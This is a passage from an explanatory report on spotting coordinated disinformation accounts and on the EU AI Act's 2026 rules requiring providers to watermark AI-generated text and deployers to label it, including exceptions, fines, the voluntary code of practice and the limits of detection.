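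When a platform compares many accounts, some pairs can match by chance. If a million accounts shared all five links, they would form about 500 billion pairs, and roughly 156,000 would match by chance. With ten links, the expected number of chance matches falls to about 0.05. A platform therefore needs long records or several independent kinds of evidence.

Behaviour shows that accounts coordinate, but this doesn't prove deception, since fans of a band and volunteers in an election campaign also post together. The operator of a disinformation campaign can try to avoid detection by adding random delays, using separate devices and running fewer accounts, although that raises the campaign's cost and limits its reach. Outside researchers usually can't see device or connection data, so they depend on what platforms choose to share.

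### The duty to mark and label

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers, who supply AI systems, to mark generated text in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated (Article 50(2)). Deployers, who use these systems, must disclose that text is AI-generated or manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest (Article 50(4)).

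The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act on July 8. Providers whose systems were already on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026, to start marking, according to the European Commission's overview of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, explains that nobody has to mark content already in circulation before August 2. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

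Both duties have exceptions for text. Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing. The European Commission (2026) gives spelling and grammar correction as examples. Deployers don't have to label a public-interest text if it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the Commission's guidelines require a substantive review rather than a cursory check. If an AI system materially changes the text after the review, the exception no longer applies.

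The editorial exception fits the purpose of the law, which is to tell readers when no person has taken responsibility for a text. But it depends on whether someone takes responsibility, not on whether the text is true. A partisan site whose editors carefully review and approve false articles could qualify, while a small charity that publishes a chatbot's accurate health advice without review has to label the advice.

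The code of practice is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show they comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers. Under the code, a watermark alone is enough for plain text, which can't carry attached data as an image file can.

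Signatories must also supply a way to detect their marks, but they may restrict detection for text to verified experts until the technology improves. The code's list of these experts includes fact-checkers, researchers and regulators, but not social networks, the only organisations that could scan most posts. The code does encourage providers to make their tools available within platforms.

The code also notes the limits of ordinary detectors, which work without a mark. It makes these methods, which it calls "forensic detection", optional because they were not mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements when the code was published.

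A legal duty helps mainly by making large providers cooperate, which watermarking requires. It has little effect on someone who secretly runs an open model and never intended to label its output. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, argues that the rules can improve transparency and accountability but can't by themselves deal with threats such as foreign interference.

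Labels may also put honest publishers at a disadvantage. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Politico report in which Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge cites evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated. If that holds for news articles, publishers who obey the law will lose readers to those who don't. Readers who get used to labels may also assume that a person wrote all unlabelled text.
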